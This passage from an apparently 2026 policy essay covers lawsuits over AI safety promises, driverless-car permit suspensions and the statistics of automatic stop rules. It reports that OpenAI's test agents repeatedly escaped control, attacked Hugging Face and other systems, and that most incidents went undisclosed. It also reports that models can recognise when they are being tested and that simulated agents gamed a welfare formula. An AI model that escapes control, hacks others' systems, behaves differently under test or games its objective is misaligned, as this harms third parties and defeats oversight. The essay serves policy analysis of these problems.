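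The second claim is public nuisance, which means a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that a whole community shares, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. This claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing threatens every computer connected to the internet, and that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself.

California's courts have applied nuisance law broadly before. In 2017, an appeals court held three paint companies responsible for lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it decades earlier while knowing it was dangerous. But Hugging Face's servers are private property, and OpenAI can argue that breaking into them wronged one company rather than the public. It can also argue that it has since fixed the problem, leaving nothing to abate. The state answers that there were other victims, including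 databases of software code and a foreign government's health records.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the nuisance. He also asks for civil penalties, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and any profits it made from the violations. These orders would be binding, and a judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying them. The orders could require OpenAI to stop testing dangerous models until it had better isolation and monitoring. But as reported, the orders Bonta seeks would not take ChatGPT or any other product off the market.

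OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company took misalignment seriously and would keep working with Bonta's office (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Pusateri's objection to the state's choice of defendant may be fair, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI's own statements were misleading. It also implies that OpenAI's rivals can't reliably control their agents either, which makes the problem sound worse.

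### Whether SB 53 is part of the case

SB 53 does not appear on the complaint's title page or in its introduction. The act could still matter under the unlawful prong, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own policies. He would have to show that those policies were in the framework SB 53 requires, since breaking a purely internal rule doesn't violate the act.

SB 53's ban on false statements has a good-faith exception and covers only particular subjects. The fraudulent prong has neither limit, which is a good reason not to depend on SB 53.

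In 2025, Bonta cleared OpenAI's restructuring after the company signed a binding agreement with the state. Its security commitments include an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security (Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying Politico). Delaware's attorney general, who also had to clear the restructuring, said the committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. This is a rare case of a state turning part of a developer's internal oversight into an obligation to the state, though the committee still decides whether to halt a release.

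### What counts as one violation

California is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If both defendants are liable, that makes $5,000 per violation, and the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts:

| If one violation is | Number | Penalty for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| One misleading safety policy | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each incident OpenAI didn't disclose | 53 | $265,000 |
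| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that attacked Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each person misled, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

The statute doesn't define a violation, so judges decide how to count them based on the case. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual marketing and instructional communications, found roughly 240,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related false advertising law, and charged $1,250 for each.

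OpenAI published its safety statements online to a very large audience, so a similar count could produce an enormous penalty. But a judge can set a penalty below the maximum, and would probably hesitate to impose billions for a web page that few customers had read. Counting this way also gives the state a strong reason to focus on OpenAI's statements rather than the attack, because the attack happened once and a single assurance can reach millions of people.

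### Florida and the promise of 20%

The clearest use of a voluntary safety promise so far is in a lawsuit filed before the attack. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, mainly over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to children and other users. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026)).

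In 2023, OpenAI promised that a new "superalignment" team would use 20% of the company's computing power over four years to work out how to control AI smarter than people. Florida alleges that OpenAI gave this work only 1% to 2%, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*.

A promise with a number in it is much easier to check than a promise of "appropriate safeguards". OpenAI could still answer that the four years don't end until July 2027. It could also point out that it promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" in 2023, which could be a very small share of what it has now. But it disbanded the team in 2024, which makes it hard to argue that it was still on course.

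In September, Florida filed a further motion asking the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. After Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until they had more safeguards. The motion may not have caused the pause, because OpenAI had been holding back some training since the summer for its own reasons.

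### The suit to freeze frontier development

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX's AI division in the same court, asking for far more drastic orders. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. They want two orders, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones as of 12 November 2026. The second would bar them from letting AI systems independently conduct or direct research into more capable AI.

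The nonprofits rely on the unlawful and unfair prongs. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: AI self-improvement, the pursuit of superintelligence or artificial general intelligence, and the deployment of systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. They also call this conduct a public nuisance.

Unlike California, they rely mainly on the executives' warnings rather than the companies' promises. For example, they quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and argue that nobody who believes this should be allowed to continue.

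They face several obstacles that Bonta doesn't:

An attorney general can sue for the public, but since 2004 a private plaintiff has had standing under the Unfair Competition Law only if it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The Irreplaceable Education Fund says it shifted resources from other work to deal with AI risks. That may be enough, because California's supreme court held in 2023 that an organisation can sue if it spent staff time countering a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it wasn't just preparing for the lawsuit. To sue for nuisance, a private plaintiff normally needs an injury different in kind from everyone else's.

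To show causation, the nonprofits must connect their losses to what each company did, not just to general alarm about AI. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence against Meta. The largest harm they fear, a permanent loss of human control, hasn't happened, so they would have to persuade a judge that it is likely enough to justify an order now. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, thinks they have good evidence of safety problems but a much weaker case for this injunction. He objects that they tend to treat incomplete understanding of AI as an inability to control it. People don't fully understand all medicines either, but regulators can still limit the risks.

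**Judicial competence.** The court would have to decide which systems are "more capable". If a new model were better at chemistry but worse at programming, the order wouldn't make clear whether the company could release it. Judges can appoint experts, as when a three-member technical committee monitored Microsoft after its antitrust case. But California's courts may decline to act under the Unfair Competition Law if a case would require them to decide complex policy questions that belong to legislators or regulators. A freeze on an industry is an obvious candidate for this, especially when the legislature has just chosen to regulate that industry through disclosure.

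Earlier class actions show how a judge might react to the nonprofits' lawsuit. In June 2023, plaintiffs accused OpenAI of taking personal data to train its models and asked for a temporary freeze on commercial development of its products. They withdrew the case within three months. In May 2024, a federal judge dismissed a similar class action, saying the complaint was too long and full of policy grievances that a court couldn't resolve. The nonprofits' complaint is much shorter, at 63 pages, and they can cite real attacks, which nobody could in 2023.

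Even if they won, the result would be a moratorium and not a stop rule, since it would begin on a fixed date whatever the models turned out to do. As reported, it has no condition for starting again. The other suits differ on exactly this point:

| Plaintiff | Filed | Limit on development or testing | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | June 2026 | No new OpenAI models without outside oversight | Motion pending in mid-November |
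| Eight states | October 2026 | No self-improving OpenAI models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values | No reported ruling |
| Four nonprofits | 12 November 2026 | Nothing more capable than the best systems of that day, from five developers | No reported ruling |
| California | 16 November 2026 | An end to OpenAI's alleged unlawful practices and the nuisance | No reported ruling |

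Florida's limit would be the easiest to apply, because a judge can check whether an overseer is in place. The eight states' limit sounds more permissive than a freeze but might have much the same effect, because no developer can yet guarantee alignment. The companies also face legal pressure if they do slow down. In September, chatbot subscribers sued several of them for allegedly agreeing to do so.

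### The defences to expect

No detailed answer from OpenAI to California's suit was public by early December, but three defences are common in cases about corporate promises.

The first defense is that the statement was vague praise, which lawyers call puffery. No reasonable customer relies on a claim like "the best coffee in town", and a court may decide the same about "we take safety seriously". "Appropriate safeguards" is nearly as vague. "Constant oversight" is more definite because it makes a factual claim that someone was always watching.

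A company can also argue that its statement was about the future. Courts generally don't treat a broken promise as deceptive without evidence that the company didn't intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for making it. This defence covers most promises to halt. Suppose a developer promises to pause training if a model crosses a threshold, then changes its mind two years later. If it meant the promise and announced the change before acting on it, a deception claim would have little basis. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in roughly this way.

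A company can also invoke free speech. The US Constitution protects speech on matters of public concern very strongly, but it doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. In the late 1990s, an activist named Marc Kasky used the Unfair Competition Law to sue Nike over its statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike said it was taking part in a public debate. California's supreme court ruled in 2002 that the statements were commercial, because Nike had made them to protect its sales. The US Supreme Court took the case but dismissed it without deciding the question, and Nike settled for $1.5 million. OpenAI could still raise this defense, particularly for essays and testimony about AI policy. The defense would be less likely to succeed for a document that tells customers how OpenAI tests its products.

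### Whether such suits teach companies to promise less

Like SB 53, deception law gives companies a reason to say less. Nike's response to the 2002 ruling is some evidence for this. It held back its next corporate responsibility report, so the public learned less about its factories. The nonprofits' suit could similarly discourage executives from warning about the dangers of AI, because it uses their frankness about those dangers against their companies.

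But Nike's silence ended in 2005, when it published a new report that named more than 700 supplier factories and was far more specific than its earlier statements. Customers and campaigners still wanted information, and a list of factories is safe to publish if it's correct. OpenAI also responded to California with a specific claim. On the day of the suit, it announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, according to Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*. The state could use that claim in court if it turned out to be false.

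Staying silent about safety would also protect developers less than this argument implies, because neither a nuisance claim nor an unfair-practice claim requires a promise. If OpenAI had said nothing about its sandboxes, its agents would still have attacked Hugging Face, and Bonta could still have sued over the danger. In any case, state laws already require the largest developers to publish a framework.

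As with SB 53, the argument works better for promises to halt, because a company doesn't know in advance how much stopping at a threshold will cost, and so can't be sure it will keep the promise. If it promises to monitor every test, it can protect itself by doing that monitoring, which is what the public wants.

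## Driverless car permits, a binding regime that has halted deployment

California's suit against OpenAI may take years, and the state will have to persuade a court before it can make the company stop anything. The state can act much faster against driverless cars. Operating one on its public roads requires a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which can suspend or restrict the permit without going to court first. The DMV suspended the permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, in October 2023. In November 2026 it barred Waymo, a sister company of Google, from the state's freeways.

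### What an operator has to show

California's current rules date from 28 April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test its vehicles first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for a deployment permit. Each stage must cover at least 50,000 miles, or 500,000 for heavy trucks.

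The main part of the application describes the company's safety case, which California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The company also submits its records of test miles, collisions, hard braking and stranded cars, and specifies the conditions its cars can handle. It signs its plans and reports under penalty of perjury. The DMV can ask for more data and consult outside experts, and it approves the application only if satisfied that the risk is not unreasonable.

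A robotaxi company also answers to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan for Waymo's larger service area and new vehicle.

A driverless car company has to persuade the DMV to approve a deployment before it begins, whereas under the AI laws a developer in California or the EU can generally release a model without anyone's approval, and the authorities then have to find a breach. The car company also has to apply again if it wants to use a new type of road, enter a new area or raise its cars' top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

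### The grounds for a halt

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists ten reasons for which the DMV can suspend, revoke or restrict a deployment permit on 30 days' notice. They include inadequate insurance, misleading information, failure to answer the DMV's questions and an unreasonable risk of accident or injury. On nine other grounds the DMV can act immediately. The most relevant are these:

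- The cars have autonomous functions that the company didn't disclose.
- The company has misrepresented information about the safety of its driving system.
- The cars are subject to an open federal recall of the driving system, in which case the suspension covers only those cars.
- The deployment poses an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the cars keep running until an investigation is complete.

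None of the grounds for withdrawing a permit is a crash rate, an injury count or any other measure of harm. The rules do set some numerical limits, such as requiring a company to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds and to direct its cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of a message. A company that breaks these rules can lose its permit, but a company that obeys them all could still have dangerous cars.

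The recall ground comes closest to an automatic halt, because anyone can look up whether a recall is open. Even then, the DMV "may" suspend the permit but doesn't have to, so every halt under these rules is discretionary.

A company that receives an immediate order has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days. The order stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director or one of its employees conducts the hearing, so it is not an independent appeal, but the company can go to court afterwards. The DMV must lift the order once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the problem.

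### Cruise, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked them into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

Cruise staff met the DMV and the highway patrol the next day. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video shown at the meeting ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise didn't mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October.

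On 24 October, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. This was 22 days after the collision and 11 days after the DMV received the full video. The DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave two main reasons: the cars were not safe for the public, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The suspension had no end date. Cruise could still test with a safety driver, but police could impound any car it ran under a suspended permit.

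Cruise disputed the account of the meeting. A law firm it hired to investigate concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole video but a poor internet connection had probably interfered, and that staff hadn't pointed out the dragging. It's hard to say how much the omission contributed to the suspension, because the full video revealed the dragging and the omission at the same time.

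The order applied only in California, but Cruise stopped its driverless cars everywhere within days (Hull and Welch, 2023, *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles*). It never regained permission to run without a human driver in California. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the suspension was not the only cause. Cruise also paid about $2.1 million in total to two regulators and in a federal criminal case over its reporting of the crash, a trivial sum for General Motors compared with the loss of the permit.

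The DMV had been more lenient that August, after Cruise cars blocked emergency crews, froze at intersections and collided with a fire engine. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that, at the time, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, which seemed too drastic. The DMV instead persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. The 2026 rules let the DMV order such a cut, or limit the roads, hours or weather in which a company operates.

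### Waymo, November 2026

The DMV used its new power on Waymo about six months later. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It found that Waymo's repeated incursions into construction zones, where people were working, posed an imminent hazard (Long Beach Post, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The restriction applied to both of Waymo's driverless permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The public learned of it only on 17 November (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard"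 warning*, 2026).

Waymo could continue on ordinary streets, and on freeways with a trained specialist at the wheel. It also paused its driverless freeway rides outside California, in Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Like Cruise, it went further than the order required. This was probably prudent, since a company can't easily convince Arizona regulators that its software is safe when California regulators have just called it a hazard.

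Waymo had already tried to solve the problem. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the company paused freeway rides in May after several cars drove into construction closures, changed its software, and began to return in late July. When the fault recurred in November, the DMV concluded that the earlier measures had failed. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's spokesman as referring to "prior restrictions" as well as fixes, so Waymo may not have handled the first pause alone. This time, Waymo has to show the DMV that its corrections work before it can return.

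The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, but has given no timetable (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By early December, there was no sign that it had lifted the restriction.

### Whether an injury rate would have stopped the cars

Waymo has an excellent safety record on average. In September 2026, it published an analysis of 271 million driverless miles (Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). According to the company's post, as quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%.

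Those two figures imply about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers, or roughly 0.7 and 3.8 per million miles. Waymo did this analysis itself, but independent research also found a lower crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

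Suppose California had a rule that halted driverless cars automatically when they did worse than some limit. Here is how four possible versions would have applied to Waymo in early November:

| The cars must stop if | Waymo's position | Halt? |
|---|---|---|
| They have more injury crashes per mile than human drivers | 82% fewer | No |
| They have more than half as many as human drivers | 18% as many | No |
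| They injure anyone in a freeway construction zone | No injuries in the Route 101 incident | No |
| They enter an active freeway closure after a fix for that fault | Three cars did so on 5 November | Yes |

A limit set at the human injury rate would not have stopped the cars, because Waymo's average rate would have had to rise more than fivefold to reach it. An incursion that hurts nobody doesn't raise the rate. Even if all three cars had hit workers on 5 November, Waymo's total would have risen only from about 185 injury crashes to 188. The average is also a poor measure of freeway safety. Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways only in 2025 and stopped for a time in May, so most of the 271 million miles were probably on ordinary streets.

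The last rule in the table would have worked, but it's easy to write in hindsight. Before 2026, a regulator would have had to guess that construction closures would cause the trouble, rather than floods, school buses or railway crossings. A more general rule could require a halt whenever a fault recurs after the company has fixed it. Somebody would then have to decide whether, for example, trying to pass a line of police cars is the same fault as ignoring a row of cones.

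### Whether it should have

There is a serious argument that the cars should have stayed on the freeways. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. If the cars have the same advantage on freeways, banning them there could cause more injuries than it prevents. Nobody had been hurt in the episodes, which Waymo called "largely isolated incidents".

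The lack of injuries is weak evidence, though. Potter reports that Waymo told federal regulators in June about more than a dozen incursions, so with the three in November there were at least 16. If one incursion in 20 injured someone, 16 in a row without an injury would happen about 44% of the time (0.95^16). A car that hits a worker on foot at freeway speed is likely to kill or badly injure them.

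The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers choose to ride in a robotaxi and benefit from its good record, but road crews don't choose to work in front of one. Because every car runs much the same software, one fault can affect the whole fleet. Three cars made the same mistake in the same place, which three human drivers would be much less likely to do independently.

The DMV's order was therefore reasonable, mainly because it was narrow. It removed the cars from the roads where they had a known fault and left them on the streets where they had built most of their record. An order suspending the whole service, the only kind available in 2023, would have been much harder to justify given Waymo's figures.

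### Federal recalls

Federal law also requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses. Waymo's June report led to a recall of nearly 4,000 cars. A recall normally requires a repair but doesn't forbid owners to drive the cars in the meantime, and companies can often repair driverless cars with a software update.

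California's rules give recalls more force. A company that files a defect report with NHTSA must send the DMV a copy the same day, and the DMV can then suspend the permit for the affected cars until the recall is closed. A recall may not fix the problem, however. Waymo reported the defect and changed its software, but its cars still drove into a closure five months later.

### What voluntary schemes lack

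The DMV could act quickly because it could withdraw a permit without proving in court that Cruise had broken a promise or that Waymo had caused an injury. A government that wants to stop a frontier model needs some other power, such as the export controls that the United States used on Anthropic's models.

Companies must also report crashes, stranded cars and miles driven to the DMV, which can demand video and sensor data about particular incidents. When the police issue a notice of a traffic violation by a driverless car, the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. According to the Assembly briefing, these notices carry no set penalty, but they can alert the DMV to a pattern of violations.

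Even so, the DMV first heard about the dragging from another agency, and millions of people could watch a video of the Waymo on Interstate 280. It is much easier to catch a company withholding information when its product operates in public. OpenAI runs its tests on its own computers, and California alleges that the company did not disclose most of its losses of control. A duty to report is therefore more important for AI developers than for car companies, and harder to enforce.

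Finally, the DMV doesn't earn money from deployment. It charges $3,275 to process an application but, unlike the company, doesn't lose fares when the cars stop. It still faces political pressure. Its director welcomed the 2026 rules partly because they "support the growth of the AV industry". By June 2026, the DMV had taken formal action against only two companies, Cruise and Pony.ai. A Pony.ai test car had hit a road divider and a sign in 2021.

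## Whether a numerical stop rule can work

Every halt that California imposed on a driverless car company depended on an official's decision. Whether a numerical limit could replace that decision depends on the kind of harm. Some AI systems make frequent mistakes that people can count, such as tumours missed on a scan. Others might very rarely do enormous damage, and it's much harder to set a limit for these systems because there may be nothing to count until the damage has happened.

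### Frequent errors

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read scans and halts its use if the model misses more than 10% of 200 confirmed cases in a month, that is, at least 21. The hospital considers a true miss rate of 8% acceptable and one of 12% a fault. A model with an 8% rate misses 16 cases a month on average, but more in some months by chance. If each case has the same probability p of being missed, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k misses is C(200, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(200 − k), where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of 200. The probability of a halt is the sum of these probabilities from k = 21 to k = 200.

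For the acceptable model, the answer is 12.2% in any one month. Over 12 months, the chance of at least one false halt is 1 − 0.878^12, or 79%. For the faulty model, the chance of a halt in the first month is 77%. The table shows how this changes with the number of cases, keeping the limit at 10%:

| Confirmed cases a month | Misses needed for a halt | False halt in a given month (true rate 8%) | At least one false halt in a year | Fault caught in the first month (true rate 12%) |
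|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 | 21% | 94% | 56% |
| 100 | 11 | 18% | 90% | 67% |
| 200 | 21 | 12% | 79% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 101 | 1% | 12% | 97% |

The rule works well with 1,000 cases a month but is hardly worth having with 50, because it would almost certainly stop a good model within a year and would fail to catch a bad one in its first month nearly half the time. A hospital that confirms 200 cases a month would need five months to collect 1,000, and a faulty model would miss about 120 of them while the hospital waited.

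The hospital could instead raise the limit to 28 misses. The chance of a false halt would then fall to about 3% a year, but the chance of catching the fault in the first month would also fall, to 22%.

Clinical trials have the same problem, because researchers want to check the results before a trial ends in case a treatment is hurting people. If they test for a difference five times during a trial, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the overall risk is about 14%. They correct for this with stopping boundaries, which set a stricter standard for each check so that the overall risk stays at 5%. Stuart Pocock's 1977 version uses the same standard every time, about 1.6% for five checks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's 1979 version starts with a very strict standard, when there is little data, and gradually relaxes it to about 4% at the last check.

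The hospital could also add up evidence from month to month, using a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. It keeps a running score that compares two explanations, a 12% miss rate and an 8% one:

1. Each missed case adds 0.405 to the score, the natural logarithm of 12/8.
2. Each case the model catches subtracts 0.044, the logarithm of 92/88.
3. The hospital halts the model when the score reaches 3, because the results are then about 20 times as likely under a 12% rate as under an 8% rate.

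A model with a true rate of 8% has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching that score, however often the hospital checks. A model with a 12% rate gains about 1.9 points a month, so it has about a 60% chance of reaching that score by the end of the second month. With the simple limit of 28 misses, its chance of reaching the limit by then is 39%.

The method is slow to detect when a model that started well gets worse. After six months at 8%, the score would be around −10, and a new fault would take about seven months to raise it to 3. Hospitals that monitor surgeons' results avoid this by never letting the score fall below zero. With that change, even a good system will eventually set off a false alarm, so they have to choose how often they can tolerate one.

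Most clinical trials don't stop automatically when their results cross a preset boundary. In 2002, an American trial of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women ended about three years early after the number of breast cancers crossed such a boundary. But the trial's monitoring board also weighed the treatment's other risks and benefits before recommending the halt. Medical researchers have had decades to work out these numbers, and they still usually leave the final decision to a committee.

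### Harms too rare to count

If a developer runs n independent tests, each with probability p of disaster, the chance of seeing no disaster is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For large n, it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 tests without a disaster show only that the risk per test is probably below 1%, and it takes 3 million to show that it's probably below one in a million.

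Experience alone is not a practical way to show that the risk is low for a harm that could happen once and affect everyone. Showing that the annual risk of such a catastrophe is below one in a thousand would take 3,000 years without one. Aircraft designers aim to keep catastrophic failures below about one in a billion flight hours, and proving that by test flights would take roughly 340,000 years of flying without such a failure.

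Engineers get around this by analysing the parts. Jackson and colleagues trace the method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. For example, if an attacker must get past three safeguards that each fail once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, the attacker succeeds once in a million attempts. A developer could check each safeguard with a few hundred tests.

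But if one trick defeats all three safeguards, the attacker succeeds once in 100 attempts, 10,000 times as often as if the safeguards failed independently. This is a serious possibility for AI because the safeguards may be similar models with similar weaknesses. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the method assumes engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance. That assumption suits a reactor much better than a language model, which people use for almost anything and which can fail in ways that hide the error.

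### Measuring ability instead

Because developers can't measure risk by counting disasters, they use capability thresholds and test whether a model is able to cause a disaster. A model that can't find flaws in software is unlikely to take down a power grid, and a few hundred tasks may be enough to show that it can't find them. This works well for weak models. For strong ones, it works only if the tests are hard enough and the models perform as well as they can.

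METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it typically takes people, that a model completes half the time. A stop rule could in principle use this single number, which is given in hours. But METR acknowledged in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, so it was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models.

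*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had required a halt at a 24-hour horizon, nobody could have said whether the model had passed the limit.

METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. For instance, they designed evaluations for METR's staff, who didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

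The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same error applied to a horizon of 27 hours, the true figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the current rate of progress, a halt at a fixed horizon could then come about four months too early or too late.

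The gap may be larger for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the ones OpenAI found for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark and internal estimates could both be right, since they measure different things. But a "stop at 24 hours" rule would apply to one kind of task and not the other, so lawmakers would have to specify the tasks as well as the number.

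Some critics, such as Lewis (2026) in *General capability*, go further and doubt that any scale of AI ability has equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives an example from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Equal steps matter less for a simple capability limit, which only needs a measure that puts models in the right order. They matter much more for a rule about speed, such as Anthropic's threshold for AI progress at twice the normal rate. METR estimated that the rate of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That interval covers everything from a modest speed-up to one well past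 the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the study and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Harder tasks don't help if a model recognises that it's being tested and behaves differently. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models have improved a lot since then. A model can recognise a test without cheating on it, but this ability weakens every number in this section, including the 3/n bound. If a model behaves well only in tests, a developer can learn very little about its behaviour in deployment from three million clean tests.

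### Proposals for a limit on risk itself

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit risk directly. A risk threshold might prohibit a model from raising the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because a model's capabilities matter only insofar as they lead to harm, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that limit to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do. They think regulators should ultimately set the limits on risk.

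This is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't produce an automatic halt, because someone still has to translate risk into capability.

Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than one chance in a thousand per year of a major cyberattack. To apply this limit, experts have to estimate how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. If careful experts' answers ranged from one in 100 to one in 100,000, the choice of expert would decide whether the model was legal. Jackson and colleagues compared two ways to make these estimates, one based on scenarios and the other on networks of linked probabilities. They found no consensus on the best method, although the EU's code asks companies to use the "state of the art".

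Later proposals show how much a formula can leave open:

- Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a severity score for AI incidents. Committees could order a shutdown when a system exceeded set risk thresholds, so the trigger is numerical but the halt is discretionary.
- Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, proposes limits on automation based on a formula for human welfare. In a simulation, AI agents trained on the formula found a way to score well with a lot of automation and little redistribution, which was the opposite of its purpose.
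- ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, wants developers to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety once models reach a set score on a public index of capability. The post assumes that every five points double the danger, and admits that this is heavily simplified.

Kandasamy's result is a useful warning because the agents found a loophole in the formula even though its designer wasn't trying to cheat. A company with billions of dollars at stake would look harder for one.

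### The case for an automatic halt

The argument for taking the decision out of people's hands has three premises:

1. The pressure to continue is greatest when a halt is due, so a company should commit itself beforehand.
2. A fixed limit leaves less room for rationalising than a judgement made on the day.
3. Outsiders can check whether a system crossed a limit and whether the halt followed.

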